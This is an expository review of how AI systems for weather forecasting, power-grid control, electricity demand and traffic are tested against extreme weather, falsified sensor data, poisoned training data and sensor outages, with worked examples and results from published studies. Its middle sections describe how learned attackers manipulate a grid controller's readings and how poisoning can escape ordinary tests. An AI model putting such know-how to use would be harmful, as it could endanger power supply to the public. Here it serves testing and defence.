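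Other comparisons have reached different conclusions. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, a 2026 study of these disagreements, cites earlier work in which AI models did slightly better than physics-based ones on the most extreme 5% of heat and wind events. Results also vary by disaster. In a 2026 presentation, Zhang and colleagues noted that AI models forecast the North American winter storm of 2021 well but did worse than the physics-based HRES model on that year's Pacific Northwest heatwave.

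Part of the disagreement comes from what the forecasts represent. GraphCast and similar models learn to minimise squared error, so they predict the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose there is an 80% chance of 36°C tomorrow and a 20% chance of 42°C, and the record is 40°C. The average is 37.2°C, which will be 4.8 degrees too low if the hotter outcome occurs, even though the odds used to calculate it were right. An *ensemble* is a set of forecasts that together show the range of possible outcomes. With the same odds, about ten forecasts in an ensemble of 50 would exceed the record.

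This averaging explains the AI models' underestimates better than it explains HRES's smaller errors. On the hotter day, a single forecast drawn at random from the same odds would have a larger average squared error than the averaged forecast (28.8 against 23.0), so HRES probably had some other advantage, such as its finer resolution. In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) re-evaluated the 2020 forecasts on a coarser grid and found that the choice of reference data also matters. Two days ahead, the AI models had smaller errors on heat and cold records when the reference was ERA5, but HRES did best when it was ECMWF's operational analysis. On the wind records that occurred, HRES had smaller errors with either reference.

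### Newer models and the remaining gap

Two studies from October 2026 tested AI ensembles, which avoid the averaging problem. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on heat over land in 2022. Depending on the lead time, 39–45% of heat records were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for WeatherGen. A simple statistical correction lowered the physics-based ensemble's figure to 9–16%, but the corrected ensemble predicted records too often.

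Wessel and colleagues also used the *Brier score*, the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability of an event and *o* is 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A 30% forecast of a record that then occurs scores 0.49. For heat records forecast three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score was 24% lower than that of the physics-based ensemble, and WeatherGen's was 21% lower.

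Measurements from 5,778 weather stations supported this ranking, but the AI models looked less impressive against them. About half of the station records (50–52%) were hotter than every member of the AI ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based ensemble. The AI models' advantage also depended on the reference dataset. It was clear against the operational analysis but inconsistent against ERA5. The two datasets shared only 317,268 heat records for 2022, out of 622,799 in ERA5 and 795,818 in the operational analysis.

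Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles on heat, cold and wind in 2022. For heat and wind, their main score is:

∫ᵤ^∞ [*F*(*z*) − **1**{*x* ≤ *z*}]² d*z*

Here *u* is the old record, *F*(*z*) is the forecast probability of a value no higher than *z*, *x* is the value that occurred, and **1**{*x* ≤ *z*} is 1 if *x* is no higher than *z* and 0 otherwise. The score covers only values above the old record, but it penalises false alarms as well as missed records. Two days ahead, with ERA5 as the reference, the AI ensembles scored 18–34% better than the physics-based one for heat and 34–41% better for cold. For wind, three of them scored 16–19% better, while a small version of the AI model GenCast scored 29% worse. The AI ensembles' advantage shrank at longer lead times, falling to 2–10% for heat at ten days.

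About 99% of WeatherNext 2's average improvement on heat came from cases in which no record was broken, because it gave less probability to records that did not happen. When a record was broken, its forecasts were 3% worse than the physics-based ones on a score that covers the whole range of temperatures. For heat far beyond the old record, they were 18% worse, though with only 28 cases. Fewer false alarms are useful, but a grid operator preparing for a heatwave would care more about how well the model forecasts the records that are broken. The results for extreme cold were more encouraging, since all four AI ensembles also did better on the events that occurred.

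AI forecasts of tropical cyclones have improved as well. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, a 2026 study of 178 tropical cyclones, found that two operational AI models outperformed ECMWF's ensemble by more near cyclones than across the globe. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a model trained on a cyclone database as well as general weather data. Its developers report that it forecasts storm strength better than HAFS, a specialised high-resolution model. A storm can also be rare because of its path. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather beat physics-based models on cyclone tracks overall but did worse than them on sudden turns, such as that of Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

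Newer models have therefore closed much of the gap for heat and cold, but not consistently for wind. The two ensemble studies do not show whether these models could forecast a storm stronger than any in their global training data. Neither study withheld extremes from the training data, and a record in one place may resemble weather from elsewhere in that data.

### Electricity demand during lockdown

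Demand forecasts can fail even when the weather is normal. When governments closed businesses in 2020 to slow the spread of COVID-19, electricity use fell suddenly. Models that relied on the calendar and the weather performed poorly from the start because neither input reflected the closures (Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude, 2020, *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*). *Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models* (2024) estimated the drop at 5.6 gigawatts (GW) in France and 3.3 GW in Germany, so a forecast that ignored the lockdown would have been too high by roughly those amounts.

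Retraining on lockdown data did not always help. In *Open-Access Data and Toolbox for Tracking COVID-19 Impact on Power Systems* (2021), a random forest, which averages many decision trees, had an average error of 8.20% both before and after retraining. Adding data on people's movements worked better, cutting a neural network's error by a reported 3.38%. *Interpretable modeling for short- and medium-term electricity load forecasting* (2020) found large errors in several flexible machine-learning models at one research facility in April 2020, probably because they had too few lockdown observations to learn from.

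Obst and colleagues had more success with a Kalman filter, which makes a small adjustment to a model after each new measurement. They also used data from Italy, which had gone into lockdown earlier, to anticipate the change in France. Both methods provided useful information sooner than ordinary retraining would have.

A model has to adapt quickly to be useful in a short disaster. Suppose a model removes 20% of its remaining error each day. An error of 5.6 GW would fall to 2.9 GW after three days and 0.6 GW after ten. That would help in a lockdown lasting weeks, but a three-day cold spell would end with about half the error remaining. A model that adapts faster, however, would also react more strongly to a faulty meter. The model must also reverse its adjustment when conditions return to normal. In France, demand rebounded almost to its earlier level soon after the restrictions ended.

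### From a forecast error to a power cut

Overestimating demand mostly wastes money, but underestimating it can cause a power cut. Suppose the AI dispatcher on the hypothetical island, which has 20 megawatts (MW) in reserve, forecasts an evening low of −4°C and demand of 120 MW. The temperature instead falls to −9°C, four degrees below anything in the dispatcher's training data.

1. The weather forecast is five degrees too warm. At the usual 1.5 MW per degree, this makes the demand forecast 7.5 MW too low.
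2. Below −5°C, heat pumps struggle and backup electric heaters switch on, so demand rises by 3 MW per degree instead of 1.5. Over the last four degrees, this adds another 6 MW that the demand model could not have learned from its data.
3. Ice stops some of the island's wind turbines, which removes 9 MW of expected supply.

The total error is 22.5 MW. After using all its reserve, the island is 2.5 MW short, although no generator has failed unexpectedly. The backup station takes an hour to start, so 2.5 megawatt-hours of demand go unmet. If each home uses 2 kilowatts, 1,250 homes lose power. If the island's largest generator, which produces 20 MW, fails during that hour, the number rises to 11,250.

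Any two of the three errors would total at most 16.5 MW, which the reserve could cover. The weather, demand and wind models might therefore all pass if tested separately. A better test would run the same cold front through the whole chain and measure how much electricity customers lose.

An ensemble of forecasts could prevent this power cut. Suppose five of 50 forecasts show −9°C or colder, so the estimated probability of a power cut is 10%. If starting the backup station early costs €4,000 and a power cut would cost €100,000, starting it is worthwhile whenever that probability is above 4%. But if all 50 forecasts are too warm to show −9°C, the estimated probability is zero and the station stays off.

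### Remedies and their evidence

One remedy is to add simulated extremes to the training data. The FourCastNet test shows how much strong storms in the training data can help, but those storms came from a reconstruction of real weather. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, use an AI weather model to find small changes in starting conditions that turn a real storm into a more extreme one. They altered Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, so that it followed a path like that of Hurricane Sandy in 2012. The altered storm's lowest pressure was more than 20 hPa below Sandy's. They propose using such storms for training, among other purposes, but producing a plausible storm does not show that a model trained on it would forecast better. In the FourCastNet study, Sun and colleagues favour physics-based simulations for training, because AI generators have not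 yet been shown to produce realistic extremes beyond their own training data.

Changing a model's training objective may also help. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) argues that if a model is large enough, how much it dampens extremes depends on its training data and objective, not its architecture. It cites tests on high-resolution American weather data in which a generative model covered extremes better after its designers switched to random noise with more extreme values.

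The evidence for physical constraints is weaker. In a real tropical cyclone, the pressure gradient roughly balances the forces associated with the wind's rotation. Sun and colleagues found that FourCastNet's forecasts broke this balance within about 200 kilometres of the storm's centre, whether or not the training data included strong storms. The version trained with strong storms forecast their strength much better but was no more physically consistent, so enforcing the balance might not have corrected the other version's forecasts.

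An alarm for unfamiliar inputs could alert operators to switch to a fallback, but deciding what counts as unfamiliar is difficult. If the alarm checks each variable separately, it will miss new combinations like the one in Dubai. If it checks every combination, it may go off almost constantly, because a weather model has so many inputs that almost every day is new in some respect. An alarm based on local records would also go off during events that the model can forecast well because it learned from storms elsewhere.

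A more practical alarm might compare the AI forecast with a physics-based one and alert operators when the two disagree. Zhang and colleagues recommend running both kinds of model in parallel. But the models are not fully independent. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) notes that AI weather models rely on physics-based modelling for their training data and starting conditions. If a disaster cut off the weather observations used to set those starting conditions, both forecasts could be wrong in the same way, and the alarm would not go off.

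## What happens when an attacker alters the data an AI controller sees?

During a disaster, an AI system usually receives accurate readings, but the conditions are unfamiliar. An attacker can feed it false readings even when conditions are ordinary. Researchers test how a system responds to such an attack by falsifying the readings in a simulator without changing the simulated equipment.

An AI adviser can relieve overloaded power lines by switching connections inside substations. If an intruder alters the data so that a heavily loaded line appears lightly loaded, the adviser may send more power down it. The line may then disconnect, shifting its power onto other lines, which may overload in turn until a whole region loses its supply.

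### The power-line experiment

Tjhay and colleagues ran this kind of test in Grid2Op on a standard model grid with 14 substations. They used an existing AI called the curriculum agent. Lehna, Viebahn and colleagues developed it from the runner-up in a 2020 competition and described it in *Managing power grids through topology actions* (2023). The agent first learns to imitate a rule-based program and then improves by trial and error. Each result is an average over 35 episodes of up to 8,064 five-minute steps.

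Three programs disturbed the readings:

- *Random faults* imitate broken meters and lost messages. At each step there is a fixed chance, from 20% to 100%, of a new fault in one reading. A fifth of the faults set the reading to zero, and the rest multiply it by a random error. Faults last half an hour on average, so about six are active at once at the 100% setting.
- *Gradient-based changes* imitate a careful intruder. At every step, the program estimates how sensitive the AI's preferred action is to each reading, then shifts the readings by up to 10% to make that action look worse.
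- *The learned attacker* uses reinforcement learning and earns more reward the worse the AI performs. It can wait for a damaging moment, then either replace a few readings with extreme values or make small changes that steer the AI towards a particular action.

The AI coped well with the first two. Its total reward and survival time mostly stayed above 90% of their baseline values, except when the chance of a new fault was 100%. Against the learned attacker, total reward, survival time and reward per action all fell below 30%.

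| Disturbance | Changed actions per 1,000 steps | Dips in reward per 1,000 steps | Area of lost reward per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random faults, 20% | 6.1 | 0.64 | 47 |
| Random faults, 40% | 14.8 | 0.80 | 146 |
| Random faults, 60% | 19.3 | 0.88 | 55 |
| Random faults, 80% | 26.6 | 0.84 | 111 |
| Random faults, 100% | 33.7 | 0.84 | 78 |
| Gradient-based changes | 1.7 | 0.62 | 10 |
| Learned attacker | 53.4 | 0.38 | 109 |

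The learned attacker did far more harm than the heaviest random faults but changed only 1.6 times as many actions, so the number of changed actions does not explain the damage by itself. Timing is a likely reason, since random faults often occur when no line is near its limit and a poor decision does little harm.

The gradient-based changes rarely altered the AI's decisions. When they did, the new action was more like the original than under the other disturbances, with an average similarity score of 0.24 compared with 0.025 or less (identical actions score 1). Reward per action rose to more than 120% of normal, which the paper presents as a sign of resilience, but the AI may just have acted less often. If total reward was about normal, it must have taken at least a sixth fewer actions. Random faults made the AI take more actions for the same reward, which would add to costs on a real grid.

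When the experiment used gradient-based changes, false readings of line flows and of demand at one substation were the most likely to change the AI's decision. A grid company could use a result like this to decide which meters to protect first.

### Problems in the resilience results

The learned attacker caused the fewest dips in reward, at 0.38 per 1,000 steps, probably because its runs ended early. They lasted fewer than about 2,400 steps on average, which works out to less than one dip per run. Most runs probably ended during their first serious fall in reward.

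As random faults become more frequent, the area of lost reward rises, falls, rises and falls again. The AI survived for more than 90% of the normal time at most of these settings, so early termination is a poor explanation. Chance is more likely, because the paper averages only 35 episodes and gives no margins of error for the table. The number of changed actions rose at every setting, so more frequent faults clearly affected the AI's decisions. Repeating the runs with more seeds and comparing all the disturbances over the same opening period would help to test both explanations.

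The learned attacker does stand out on one resilience measure, the time the grid takes to go from its largest departure from the baseline state to its closest return. This averaged 1,057 steps, or 3.7 days, under the learned attacker, compared with between 288 and 452 steps under the other disturbances.

The paper's text and tables also disagree in places. The text describes the maximum reward as negative, but the table's negative values are in the row for the minimum. The rows make sense if the table reverses the sign of the paper's formula. The text also says that gradient-based changes led to longer declines and recoveries than random faults, but in the table both were shorter at the 20% setting.

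A bigger problem is that the attackers had different limits. The gradient-based program could alter any reading by at most 10%, a limit chosen because earlier research found that a grid's usual data checks cannot detect smaller errors. The learned attacker could also replace readings with zero or a very large number, so the experiment cannot show how much of the damage came from learning rather than from this extra freedom. A simple range check would catch an impossibly large reading, although the paper says both attackers were designed to escape notice by human experts. A fairer comparison would hold the learned attacker to the same 10% limit.

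All of this concerns one AI on one small grid. A real grid has many more sensors, so a false reading might matter less, but it also has more places to attack.

### Earlier tests that cut power lines

Simulated attackers became common in this field through Learning to Run a Power Network, a series of competitions created by the French grid operator RTE. The early opponents disconnected lines in the simulated grid but did not alter the data the controller saw. In *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems*, Omnes, Marot and Donnot (2020) proposed an opponent that receives the same information as the controller and can either disconnect a line or do nothing. They wanted controllers to learn to survive the loss of a line without simulating every possible loss during operation.

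The 2020 competition used an opponent that disconnected one of the most heavily loaded lines at random times. An AI that did nothing scored 0, and one that completed every scenario scored at least 80. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) reports that the winning team, from the Chinese technology company Baidu, scored 59 and the runner-up 47. Every leading entrant failed the same nine of the 24 weekly scenarios, nearly all of them in winter, when demand was high.

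The organisers kept an opponent for the 2021 competition. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) sets out three principles for designing one. The opponent should not be so aggressive that the contest becomes unrealistic, it should be hard to predict, and it should be equally aggressive towards every contestant. Unpredictability matters because an AI could otherwise learn the opponent's habits instead of learning to run the grid.

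Testing an AI controller with random attacks can greatly understate the harm a trained attacker could do. In *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021) trained a program to disconnect power lines and tested it against competition-winning AI controllers. The program could attack at most once every 50 steps and could target only about a sixth of the lines. The researchers also excluded lines whose loss would cause an immediate blackout. With no attacks, Baidu's AI lasted all 864 steps, or three days. It lasted an average of 104 steps against random attacks and seven steps, or 35 minutes, against the trained attacker.

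That attacker had full access to the AI's internal settings, which a real intruder might not have, so Pan and colleagues also trained attackers on one AI and used them against another. An attacker trained on an AI called KAIST cut the survival time of a second AI, NANYANG, from 451 steps to 98. Hiding an AI's code is therefore weak protection if an attacker can practise on a similar system.

The same experiment suggests that normal performance is a poor way to choose the most robust AI. KAIST performed much better than NANYANG without attacks. Against an attacker trained on a third AI, KAIST scored lower (−23.1 versus −6.8) but survived slightly longer (444 steps versus 409).

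*Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) includes a test of this kind on a larger grid, with 118 nodes and a simulated opponent. A controller that passes such a test may still fail when its readings are false. The leading competition entrants, for example, checked their proposed actions in a simulation before taking them. If an intruder had falsified the readings, the simulation would have started from the same false data.

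### Newer tests of falsified data

AI can also control local electricity networks, where rooftop solar panels and batteries can push the voltage too high or too low. Chung and Zhang (2026), in *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, falsified the voltage readings that such an AI receives once an hour. They compared an attack that makes one large change with one that refines its changes over 20 small steps. Both attacks could alter the readings by up to 10% of the normal voltage.

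| | No attack | One-step attack | Refined attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward (higher is better) | −7.11 | −23.34 | −19.96 |
| Voltage violations | 650 | 3,000 | 5,437 |

The one-step attack lowered the reward more, but the refined attack caused 81% more voltage violations. The two measures can rank attacks differently because the reward also counts wasted power and the cost of operating equipment. A tester who looked only at reward would prepare for the wrong attack, since customers would care more about the violations.

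*ROAM* (2026), a study of AI that defends electricity grids, tested two versions of a defence that keeps changing the grid's settings so that an intruder's knowledge goes out of date. One version let fewer stealthy attacks succeed than the other on grids with 14 and 57 nodes, but the two were almost equal on a 118-node grid. The paper suggests that the larger number of sensors dilutes a targeted attack. If so, the severe result on Tjhay and colleagues' small grid may not carry over to a national one, though the two experiments tested different kinds of AI.

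Researchers have also begun to study false data in transport. *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control* (2026) considers an attacker who sends false reports to AI traffic signals while knowing little about how they work. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing* (2026) looks for false data in vehicle routing systems. A traffic test needs to measure the whole road network, because a signal that gives one street too much green time may cause its worst queue several junctions away.

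### Poisoned training data

*Poisoning* corrupts a model through its training data. Tjhay and colleagues did not test it because they assumed that grid companies keep their AI models on secure systems and can quickly restore or retrain them. Restoring a backup would help if an intruder had replaced the model, but retraining on records the intruder had altered would give the new model the same fault.

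Ordinary tests can miss data poisoning. Suppose an intruder lowers the recorded demand on every cold evening in an island grid company's archive by 10%. An AI trained on that archive forecasts 108 megawatts on a cold evening when real demand will be 120. If testers check the model against other cold evenings from the same archive, its forecasts look accurate because those records are also 10% too low. Comparing a stressed run with a baseline run doesn't help either, because both use the same poisoned model.

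A poisoning test compares two models, one trained on trusted records and the other on a deliberately corrupted copy, by running both through the same scenarios. Testers can corrupt 1%, 5% and 10% of the records in turn to find out how much corruption causes harm. This is expensive because each version must be trained from scratch, and a company that buys a finished model usually cannot do it. The company can still check the model against its own protected meter records.

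An attacker can also corrupt the reward that a reinforcement learning system learns from. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites research on false and delayed rewards. A delay can be harmful even if every value is correct. If the penalty for a blackout arrives an hour late, the AI may learn to avoid whatever it did in the meantime, which could be the action that restored power.

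Models that keep learning while in use face a further risk because they also learn from the false readings. The Kalman filter that helped to forecast French electricity demand during lockdown would also have adapted to falsified meter readings. A test of such a model should continue after accurate readings resume, to check whether the forecasts return to normal.

Lizos and colleagues propose having several AI controllers, trained on different data, vote on each decision. Each vote counts for more if the controller has performed well and agrees with the others. This should help against one poisoned controller. But if three of five controllers were trained on the same poisoned archive, they would outvote the two sound ones, whose votes would then count for even less.

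### Defences and unfamiliar attackers

*Adversarial training* exposes an AI to attacks while it learns. Pan and colleagues trained copies of the KAIST controller this way against different attackers, then measured how many of the 864 steps each copy survived.

| Attacker used in training | No attack | Random attacks | Learned attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 738 | 65 | 46 |
| Random | 746 | 102 | 24 |
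| Random, favouring busy lines | 776 | 91 | 39 |
| Learned | 864 | 308 | 333 |

Training with the learned attacker helped in every test, including the one without attacks. Training with random attacks helped against random attacks, but survival against the learned attacker fell from 46 steps to 24. The size of that drop is uncertain because each group had only three trained models, but the scores also got worse. A utility that had tested only with random attacks would have concluded that the training worked.

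Even the best version lasted little more than a day under attack. The final test also appears to have used the same learned attacker as the training. Pan and colleagues left a longer contest, in which the attacker and controller keep adapting to each other, for later work. The 333 steps may therefore overstate how long the improved controller would survive against an intruder who has studied it.

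Chung and Zhang expect training against their refined attack to protect against the one-step attack too, because they regard the one-step attack as weaker. It is weaker when measured by voltage violations, but it reduced the reward more, so testers should try both attacks on the trained controller.

After a standard evaluation, *ROAM* tested its defence against an attacker that had learned to beat it. On one measure, the worst results were 2.6 times worse on the 14-node grid and 1.9 times worse on the 57-node grid. The ranking of the two versions mostly stayed the same, so the standard test was still useful for choosing between them, but it overstated how well either would do. Any comparisons made on the Mjölnir testbed will also depend on which attackers it includes.

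*Input checks* reject suspicious readings before the AI uses them. A simple range check would block the learned attacker's most extreme values but let through small changes within the normal range. Making the check stricter causes false alarms. With readings every five minutes, a check that wrongly rejects 1% of them would raise about three false alarms a day.

A good test of an input check also includes unusual but genuine data. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) tests an AI controller for a local grid with falsified measurements, and separately with unfamiliar patterns of demand and solar power. Without such cases, a check that rejected everything unusual would score well, even though it would keep the AI from operating during a heatwave.

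*Physical consistency checks* compare readings with one another, for example to see whether the power entering and leaving a substation balances. They catch a single false reading more reliably than a range check does, but an attacker who controls several meters may be able to keep the totals consistent. *Breaking the Flow and the Bank*, a 2025 study of water networks, found that the physics of pipes and pumps restricts what an attacker can do, but some false readings passed both the physical checks and two statistical detectors. These readings could change the flow of water and significantly raise operating costs. The attacks targeted standard estimation methods, but an AI controller that relied on the same sensors would receive the same false data.

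Some defences can become less reliable when the grid changes. *Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning based Topology-Agnostic Defense for Virtual Power Plants* (2026) describes a defence that sends small test signals into the network and checks the response. According to the paper, a sudden change in the network's layout can make the expected responses wrong until the system measures them again. A storm that brings down a line could therefore weaken the defence when operators are busiest, so testers should combine false data with physical damage in the same test.

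Another approach is to keep more safety margin, which does not require predicting the attacker. Lehna and colleagues changed a rule-based controller to prefer switching actions that would keep the grid stable even if another line were then lost, and to return the grid to its original layout in calm periods. Together, the changes improved the controller's score by 27%. The test involved lost lines and accurate readings, but the extra margin should also help the grid tolerate mistakes caused by false readings.

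### After an attack is detected

A defence also needs a plan for responding to the attacks it detects. Imrell, Miotto and colleagues (2026), in *RobResilience*, tested software that decides whether a simulated service robot can carry on, needs repair or should stop. The robot drives between targets and picks up objects. The attacks disabled or interfered with its wheels, arms and grippers instead of falsifying its readings.

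The software asks three yes-or-no questions:

1. Are all the parts that the task requires free from attack?
2. Is overall performance still above a minimum?
3. Would restoring some of the affected parts make the first two answers yes?

The robot continues if the first two answers are yes, or if the third is. Otherwise it stops. The eight test scenarios cover different combinations of answers. Three pairs of runs compare similar attacks with and without a repair available:

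| Parts attacked | No repair available | Repair available |
|---|---|---|
| Both arms, while driving | Stopped | Finished after one arm was restored |
| Left wheels; other parts also attacked in the repair run | Stopped | Recovered repeatedly; final result unclear |
| Left wheels and left arm | Stopped | Finished 1.8 seconds late |

The first pair reveals a problem with the performance score. The software does not measure how well the robot is driving. It calculates the score from the number of affected parts:

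performance = e^−(*a* × required parts affected + *b* × other parts affected)

With *b* set to 0.2, losing both arms gave a score of e^−0.4, or 0.67, which is below the minimum of 0.72, so the robot stopped even though it did not need its arms to drive. Restoring one arm raised the score to about 0.81 and let the robot finish. The runs show that the software follows its rules, but not that the rules lead to good decisions.

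The second pair of runs is the least reliable. According to the paper's text, the robot finished when repairs were available, but according to its summary table, the robot stopped. The table also lists six attacked parts in that run and only one in the run without repairs, so the repairs were not the only difference. With *a* at its listed value of 0.4, losing the left wheels gives a score of 0.67, far below the stated minimum of 0.99, yet the table counts performance as acceptable in both runs.

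The researchers also turned off uncertainty in detection, so every attack was reported to the software, and they assumed that every repair worked. They leave imperfect detection and repeated runs to future work. Imperfect detection is the more urgent of the two, because all three answers depend on a list of the affected parts. If the detector misses an attack on the wheels, the software will report that the robot is fit to continue.

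## What happens when data or computing services fail?

Sensors, networks and servers also fail without being attacked. The random faults in Tjhay and colleagues' power-line experiment simulated brief failures of single readings, but a real failure can last for days or affect a whole district at once.

| Data disruption | How testers simulate it | How easily staff notice it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing readings | Delete some of the readings | Easily, unless software fills the gaps |
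| Late readings | Deliver each reading after a delay | Easily, if each reading carries the time of measurement |
| Frozen readings | Keep sending one old value as if it were new | With difficulty, because the value is plausible |
| Biased readings | Add a fixed amount or percentage | With difficulty, unless a second instrument disagrees |
| Mislabelled readings | Swap the names of two sensors, or change the units | With great difficulty after a swap, because every value is genuine |
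| A feed that stops | Cut off everything from one source | Usually at once |

Software that passes sensor data to an AI system can hide faults that would otherwise be obvious. Hamad, Mutahir and colleagues (2026), in *A Sparsity Analysis of Traffic Forecasting Architectures*, note that some outages appear as zeros in widely used data from California's road sensors. An AI traffic forecaster would then receive data indicating an empty road, with no sign that the readings were missing.

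### Frozen and missing readings

Suppose the sensor on a power line sticks at 80% of the line's limit while the true flow rises from that level by 2 percentage points every five minutes. The line reaches its limit after 50 minutes without triggering an alarm, because 80% is a normal reading. An AI adviser could make matters worse by using the line's apparent spare capacity. If it moves another 10 points of flow onto the line after 20 minutes, the true flow jumps from 88% to 98%, and the line reaches its limit after 25 minutes. An alert operator might notice that the reading didn't rise when the flow was added.

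If the reading is plainly missing, the software can report the problem at the first missed update. At that point, the true flow is 82%, so the operator has 45 minutes to act.

Late and biased readings are less dangerous than frozen ones in this example, because they still rise with the flow. Suppose an alarm sounds when the reading reaches 90%. If readings arrive 15 minutes late, the alarm sounds when the true flow is 96%. If the sensor reads 5 points too low, it sounds when the true flow is 95%. If the sensor is frozen, the alarm never sounds and the error keeps growing.

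A *timestamp*, which records when a sensor took a reading, can reveal some of these faults. If the network fails and the adviser keeps using the last message it received, the old timestamp reveals the problem. But if the sensor is stuck and its clock still works, each message pairs an old value with a new timestamp. Software can detect this by looking for values that do not change. Four identical readings in a row would trigger an alarm after 15 minutes, but steady flow in a line at night could also trigger it.

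### Withholding weather observations

Weather centres have long tested how losing data affects their forecasts. In a *data-denial experiment*, they remove one class of observations, rerun past forecasts, and measure how much accuracy falls.

ECMWF's *A comparison of observing system experiments* (2026) applies this test to the centre's AI model, AIFS, and its physics-based model, IFS. The experiment covered two three-month periods, in the summer of 2022 and the following winter. The researchers withheld four classes of data in turn:

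- conventional observations, such as those from weather stations, balloons, aircraft and ships
- satellite measurements of microwave radiation
- satellite measurements of infrared radiation
- measurements of how the atmosphere bends signals from navigation satellites

North of the tropics, both models lost the most accuracy without the conventional observations, while south of the tropics they lost the most without the microwave data. For the first three classes, the AI model's errors usually grew by a larger percentage than the physics-based model's, and in parts of the tropics by up to twice as much. But with all the data, the AI model's errors were mostly 10–25% smaller at middle and upper levels of the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere. This advantage was larger than the extra loss, so the AI model still made more accurate forecasts.

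Part of the difference arises because the same added error is a larger percentage of a smaller total. But if the AI model's normal error is 25% smaller, this raises its percentage by only a third, which is too little to explain a doubling. ECMWF suggests that a more accurate model may also be more sensitive to errors in its starting conditions, and that an AI model may do badly when those conditions differ from its training data. The centre had already seen the second problem when it upgraded the system that produces the starting conditions. The conditions became more accurate, but the AI model's forecasts got worse until engineers retuned it.

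The experiment does not cover every kind of data failure. Both models took their starting conditions from the physics-based system, so if that system had failed, neither would have had new starting conditions. The researchers also excluded the first four days of each period to let the system adjust, so the results apply to a lasting loss of data rather than the first hours of an outage.

Some newer AI systems forecast directly from observations. *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* (2026) found that one such system's errors rose only slightly when a random 30% and then 50% of its weather stations were withheld. All the other inputs stayed in place, which probably helped. *OMG-HD* (2024) also reported good results for an AI model with up to half its stations missing.

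A small loss of accuracy in a denial test can mean that other data covered the gap, or that the AI never learned to use the missing data properly. *FuXiWeather2* (2026) gives the second explanation for odd results with three types of satellite data that had often been missing in training. After the researchers filled the historical gaps with simulated observations, the same types appeared more important than they were, because the simulated data lacked realistic errors. Denial tests of an AI are therefore an unreliable guide to which instruments a weather service can do without.

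An AI should also become less confident when it loses data. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) describes a test that removes one type of observation on 24 start dates and uses the same random seeds with and without it. The uncertainty the AI attributes to its observations should rise, while the uncertainty it attributes to its own model should stay the same. A grid company could check an AI adviser's stated confidence in the same way.

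### Losing sensors together

Even scattered sensor losses can change which model is best. Hamad and colleagues trained four traffic forecasters on complete data, then removed sensors at random. The table shows the forecasters' average errors for a network of 307 sensors, on a scale that combines traffic flow, speed and road occupancy. An error above 0.33, equivalent to about 10%, counts as unusable.

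| Model | No sensors lost | 10% lost | 50% lost | Loss at which forecasts become unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D2STGNN | 0.159 | 0.666 | 3.078 | About 4% |
| Mamba4Traffic | 0.167 | 0.320 | 0.949 | About 11% |
| DCRNN | 0.218 | 0.408 | 1.107 | About 6% |
| Trafformer | 0.229 | 0.412 | 0.951 | About 4% |

D2STGNN was the most accurate model with complete data and the least accurate with 10% of the sensors missing. Hamad and colleagues cite a standard that allows up to 10% of the data to be unavailable, so gaps of this size are ordinary. A traffic authority that chose D2STGNN for its accuracy with complete data would have been slightly better off when nothing was missing but much worse off when such gaps occurred.

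The test replaced each lost reading with a zero, which may have exaggerated the harm. The average speed on this network was 63 miles per hour, so a zero was nearly eight standard deviations below average. The models received false readings as well as losing true ones, and might have done better if the software had marked the missing readings.

Tests that delete sensor data at random usually understate the harm from a storm, which can remove all the sensors in the area where operators most need them. Suppose ten of a region's 100 sensors are in the storm's path. Deleting ten at random removes, on average, one of those ten. The chance of removing all ten is about one in 17 trillion, so no practical number of random tests is likely to reproduce the storm's effect. *Forecasting Ionospheric Irregularities on GNSS Lines of Sight Using Dynamic Graphs* (2026) points out that when a random test removes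 one satellite navigation reading, a reading from almost the same place often survives, and the software can copy it.

Data loss can also depend on the values that the sensors measure. *Modeling Information Blackouts in Missing Not-At-Random Time Series Data* (2026) notes that congestion or strain on a network may make traffic sensors more likely to fail. The remaining readings would then come disproportionately from quiet roads.

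*Learning Higher-Order Interactions from Incomplete Spatiotemporal Data with Mixtures of Hypergraph Laplacians* (2026) directly compares scattered and clustered data loss. The researchers used a week of speeds from 100 detectors on freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area. They removed the data from every detector on one freeway for a full weekday, then from the same number of detectors chosen at random, and compared methods of estimating the missing speeds. The congestion score accounts for both false alarms and missed congestion. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 means the method found no real congestion.

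| Estimation method | Speed error, random loss | Speed error, whole freeway lost | Congestion score, random loss | Congestion score, whole freeway lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby detectors | 3.58 mph | 6.41 mph | 0.70 | 0.11 |
| Earlier and later readings | 5.86 mph | 6.36 mph | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Typical daily pattern | 3.13 mph | 3.37 mph | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| MoHL, the study's own method | 2.22 mph | 2.79 mph | 0.79 | 0.74 |

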